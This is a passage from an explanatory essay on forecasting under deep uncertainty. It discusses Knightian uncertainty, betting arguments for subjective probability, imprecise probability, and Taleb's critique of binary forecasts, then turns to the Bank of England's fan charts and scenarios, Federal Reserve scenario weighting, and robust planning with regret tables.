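That argument rests on arithmetic, and there is less evidence about how decision-makers use numerical probabilities. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals to test the common fear that precise probabilities bias people. Professionals who read numerical assessments were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information. But when professionals had to estimate the probabilities themselves, using numbers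 increased their overconfidence, especially among the least accurate.

The decisions in these experiments were hypothetical, so the results show that numbers change choices but not that the choices turn out better. The second result suggests that asking for numbers may not cure overconfidence by itself. The tournament volunteers, who were close to calibrated, gave numbers but also received scores.

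### Futures without a list of outcomes

In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can measure the chances, as in insurance, and uncertainty, where they cannot. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or of the interest rate twenty years ahead. In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, argue that for many important questions nobody can even list the possible outcomes, so nobody can assign them probabilities that add up to 100%. In 1900, for example, nobody could have put a probability on nuclear war.

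A forecaster in 1900 could still have estimated the chance that some war would kill more than ten million people by 1950. She would not have needed to know how it would happen, because the question has only two possible answers. This meets only part of the objection, because she must first think of the right questions, and a government will not ask for the probability of a danger it has never imagined.

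Other critics argue that unique events have no frequency and therefore no probability. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, trace this view to John Stuart Mill and Keynes, and reply that every event is unique in some way, depending on the class one puts it in. The tournament provides better evidence than either argument. Most of the events that the volunteers forecast were unique, such as the choice of a pope in 2013, yet events happened about as often as the volunteers' probabilities implied. Those questions closed within months, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts over Keynes's twenty-year horizon.

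Another argument, developed by Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s, is that everyone has probabilities, whether or not they admit it. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the government falls this year. A woman who says that the event cannot be given a probability would still buy the ticket for £1 and sell it for £99. At some price in between, she would be equally happy to buy or sell. If that price is £30, her subjective probability is 30%.

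Her prices also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose she would pay £60 for the ticket and £50 for another that pays £100 if the government survives. Someone can sell her both for £110. Exactly one will pay £100, so she is certain to lose £10. She can avoid such losses only if her prices follow the rules of probability.

This argument shows that a person's beliefs should be consistent, not that they are accurate. Someone could be consistent and still think that the government has a 99% chance of falling every year. The argument also assumes that a person has a single price for each bet, and many people do not.

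### Ranges of probabilities

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black for the same prize, which suggests they think the chance of black is below one third. But most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think the chance of yellow is below one third, and so the chance of black is above it. No single probability for black fits both choices.

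A range of probabilities does fit these choices. The chance of black could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, and someone who judges each bet by its worst case will choose as most people do. The theory of imprecise probability allows such ranges. If a woman would pay at most £20 for the government ticket and sell it for no less than £45, her probability is 20–45%.

For the town with the flood barrier, a range of 20–45% is as good as a single number, because all of it lies above 5%. A range of 2–15% is less useful because it includes values on both sides of 5%, so the town needs either more information or another rule, such as preparing for the worst case. The range still shows the council that the decision depends on something nobody knows, which a single figure of 8% would hide.

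Ranges have drawbacks too. A scoring system has to decide how much to penalise wide ones, and choosing 20% over 18% is as hard to justify for the bottom of a range as for a single forecast. A forecaster who wants to be scored can give one number and add a range to show how easily new evidence could change it.

### Small frequent gains and large rare losses

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, accepts that people can forecast yes-or-no events but thinks this is often beside the point. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) distinguishes predicting whether something will happen from the amounts that people gain or lose. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, recounts Taleb's example of a trader who thinks the market will probably go up but has bet that it will go down. The bet makes sense if the rare falls are much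 larger than the rises.

Suppose an index rises by 1 point in 90% of months and falls by 15 points in the others. One forecaster has the chances exactly right and bets on a rise. Another badly underestimates the chance of a rise but takes into account how large the falls are.

| Stated chance of a rise | Brier score | Bet | Average result per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | On a rise | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6 points |
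| 60% | 0.18 | On a fall | 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.6 points |

The perfectly calibrated forecaster loses money while the other makes it because he ignored the size of the possible moves, not because he put the chance at 90%. If he had multiplied each chance by the size of the move, he would have bet on a fall too. Taleb makes a similar point in an essay for Edge, with the example of a publisher who accepts a book that will probably flop because it has a small chance of selling enormously.

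The harder problem is that the size of the rare loss may be unknown. Taleb and Tetlock (*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, 2013) agree that yes-or-no bets are largely immune to extreme surprises, while most real exposures are not. A forecast of whether the market will fall gets the same score if it falls by 15 points or 50.

Forecasters can ask about several thresholds, but their probabilities leave open how bad an outcome beyond the highest one would be. Suppose they give a 2% chance to a war that kills more than 10 million people. If such a war would kill just over 10 million, the expected toll is about 200,000. If it would kill a billion, the expected toll is 20 million. War deaths are heavy-tailed, so past wars don't show which figure is closer to the truth. Questions about 100 million and a billion deaths would narrow the gap, but forecasters would have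 very little experience on which to base their answers.

Taleb's objection is therefore a good reason not to trust people with money just because they have a good Brier score, but a weaker reason to do without probabilities. Avoiding any exposure to ruin is sensible when it costs little, but when protection is expensive, people still need some idea of how likely the disaster is.

### Numbers that look more scientific than they are

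In 2011 President Obama's advisers gave him estimates, from about 40% to 95%, of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Obama later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty", and Kay and King agree. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner think that the estimates were useful information, which the president could have combined. Both views have some merit, because Obama could see from the spread of estimates that his advisers disagreed, but could not have seen this from any single estimate.

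Teigen found in an early study that people thought a precise estimate more believable than a wider one that contained it. But when other participants were asked which statement they would be more sceptical about, they also chose the precise one. Forecasters who give high probabilities tend to seem more expert, although this can backfire once the audience learns how accurate they have been.

People also seem to have some sense of which subjects allow precision. In the studies of weather and climate forecasts that Teigen cites, they trusted ranges more than single figures. A wide range of prices for an air ticket suggests that the speaker knows the market, while a wide range for the distance between two cities suggests ignorance. An economist who gives a wide range for next year's growth may keep her audience's trust if they understand that growth varies.

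Many readers also misunderstand ranges, assuming that all values inside them are equally likely. They count an outcome just inside the edge as a success and one just outside as a failure, whatever confidence level the forecaster gave. Publishing the forecaster's record beside each forecast would probably help readers more than adjusting the number of digits, because the record shows how far to trust the number.

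### Questions that are hard to score

Many important questions lack the clear events and deadlines needed to score a forecast. An organisation that rewards good scores may push its staff to forecast next quarter's inflation instead of assessing whether an alliance is weakening.

Forecasters can split the larger question into smaller ones about troop numbers, defence spending or votes at a summit. The answers are informative, but an alliance could pass all these tests and still fail in a war. Harford adds that making a forecast can be valuable apart from the result. Planning exercises bring experts and decision-makers together to think about unlikely possibilities, and people who just read a number off a screen lose this benefit.

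### The Bank of England's fan charts

Since the 1990s the Bank of England has published fan charts. Each chart shows a most likely path for inflation, growth or unemployment over the next three years, surrounded by shaded bands that widen with time. The outcome should fall within the narrowest band about 30% of the time and within the whole fan about 90% of the time. The chart does not show what might happen in the other 10%.

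The Bank based the width of the fan on its past forecast errors. The nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee, who set interest rates, could then make the fan wider or lopsided. Each chart joins two halves of bell curves with different spreads. Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point for the lower half and 1.5 points for the upper half. The chance of inflation above 2% is then 1.5 / (1 + 1.5) = 60%, and the average forecast is

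2 + √(2/π) × (1.5 − 1) ≈ 2.4%

Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, tested the charts against outcomes since 2004. Three of the seven researchers work at the Bank. The inflation charts were well calibrated, but the growth charts were reliable only for the near future. The researchers also built statistical models that estimate risks from data such as oil prices and borrowing. The Bank's charts were generally more accurate about inflation, while the models seemed better at forecasting extreme growth outcomes.

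The good result for inflation deserves some caution. Each chart looks three years ahead, so two decades contain only about seven separate three-year periods. In 2022 inflation rose above 10%, far above what the Bank had expected in the summer of 2021. In the speech *Central reservations*, committee member Taylor (2026) says that much of the error came from energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, which nobody could have known in advance. That is a better excuse for the central forecast than for the fan, which is meant to allow for such surprises.

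In a 2024 review for the Bank of England, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended dropping the Bank's fan charts. He accepted past forecast errors as a starting point for estimating uncertainty, but found that the committee's adjustments had little or no basis in data and conveyed "a false sense of precision". The Bank also drew the three charts separately, although a greater risk of high inflation should change the outlook for growth and unemployment. Journalists and investors told him that the public paid the charts little attention. He wanted the Bank to publish its record of errors, describe the risks in words and show alternative scenarios.

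The Bank adopted part of this advice. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, say the Bank will keep the charts "for now" but base them only on past errors. The committee will describe the balance of risks in words. In January 2026 the Bank also published its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*. Removing adjustments that had no clear basis is an improvement, but the new wording is harder to score. If the committee says that risks to inflation are "to the upside", readers cannot tell whether it means a 55% or an 80% chance of inflation above the central forecast.

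### Scenarios

In April 2026 the Bank went further and replaced its single forecast with three scenarios because of the uncertainty caused by the war in Iran, Reuters (2026) reported. In the mildest, scenario A, energy prices followed the path implied by futures markets and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5%. The most severe, scenario C, combined stronger wage and price rises with an energy shock that Bank staff placed near the 95th percentile of the distribution implied by options prices.

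Former members of the committee told Central Banking that scenarios suit such uncertain times. Taylor welcomes scenarios too but argues that they cannot replace a central forecast, because each one departs from it, and that the uncertainty around the forecast remains even if the fan chart is removed. Without probabilities, readers may also assume that the middle scenario is the most likely.

By November the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.9%, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Bank pushes up inflation peak to 4.9 per cent*. That is well above scenario A in the Bank's April report, but it does not count against the report because the Bank never said how likely scenario A was.

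The Federal Reserve has used scenarios since the 1990s and has had the same problem. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, examine December 2007, when the worst American recession since the 1930s was starting. The Fed's staff gave policymakers a main forecast and seven alternatives, including a credit crunch, with no probabilities. Staff at the New York Fed, who spoke to bond dealers every day and supervised the largest banks, gave about a 15% chance that output would shrink. The average forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters gave this a much lower probability. These forecasts estimated how likely a recession was but, unlike the scenarios, did not describe how one could happen.

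Adrian and colleagues propose a way to connect the two. They treat each scenario as a full set of probabilities and look for the mixture that best matches an overall forecast. Suppose output has a 5% chance of shrinking in the main forecast and a 60% chance in a credit crunch, and the overall forecast gives 15%. If w is the weight on the crunch, then

0.05(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.15

and w is about 18%. If the overall forecast were 7%, the crunch would get only 4%. If it were 70%, no weight would work, which would show that the scenarios were too mild.

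On the real data for 2007, different overall forecasts implied very different weights, and the scenarios covered only part of the risk. The December 2018 scenarios covered the risks much better. The method can therefore reveal gaps in a set of scenarios, but it cannot make a weak overall forecast reliable.

### Plans that work in many futures

Planners who distrust all the probabilities can use robust planning, which means looking for a choice that does reasonably well in every future they consider. Suppose the town has to choose a sea wall. The table shows the cost of each wall plus the flood damage, in millions of pounds.

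| Wall | Small rise in sea level | Medium rise | Large rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 30 | 100 | 55 |
| Medium | 25 | 25 | 45 | 15 |
| High | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |

A wall's regret in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best wall for that future. If the sea rises a lot, the low wall costs 100 and the best wall, the medium one, costs 45, so the low wall's regret is 55. The medium wall never does much worse than the best choice, and the town can pick it without any probabilities.

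Someone who trusts her probabilities might choose differently. If she gives the three futures chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the low wall costs £25 million on average and the medium wall £27 million. If the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, the averages are £34 million and £29 million. The medium wall therefore costs £2 million more on average if her first probabilities are right, but saves £5 million if the chance of a large rise is really 20% rather than 10%.

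Robust planning still depends on a judgement about which futures to include. If the planners included a rise so large that only the high wall would save the town, they would probably choose the high wall. They leave out a sudden ten-metre rise because they think it too unlikely to plan for, which is an unstated judgement of probability.
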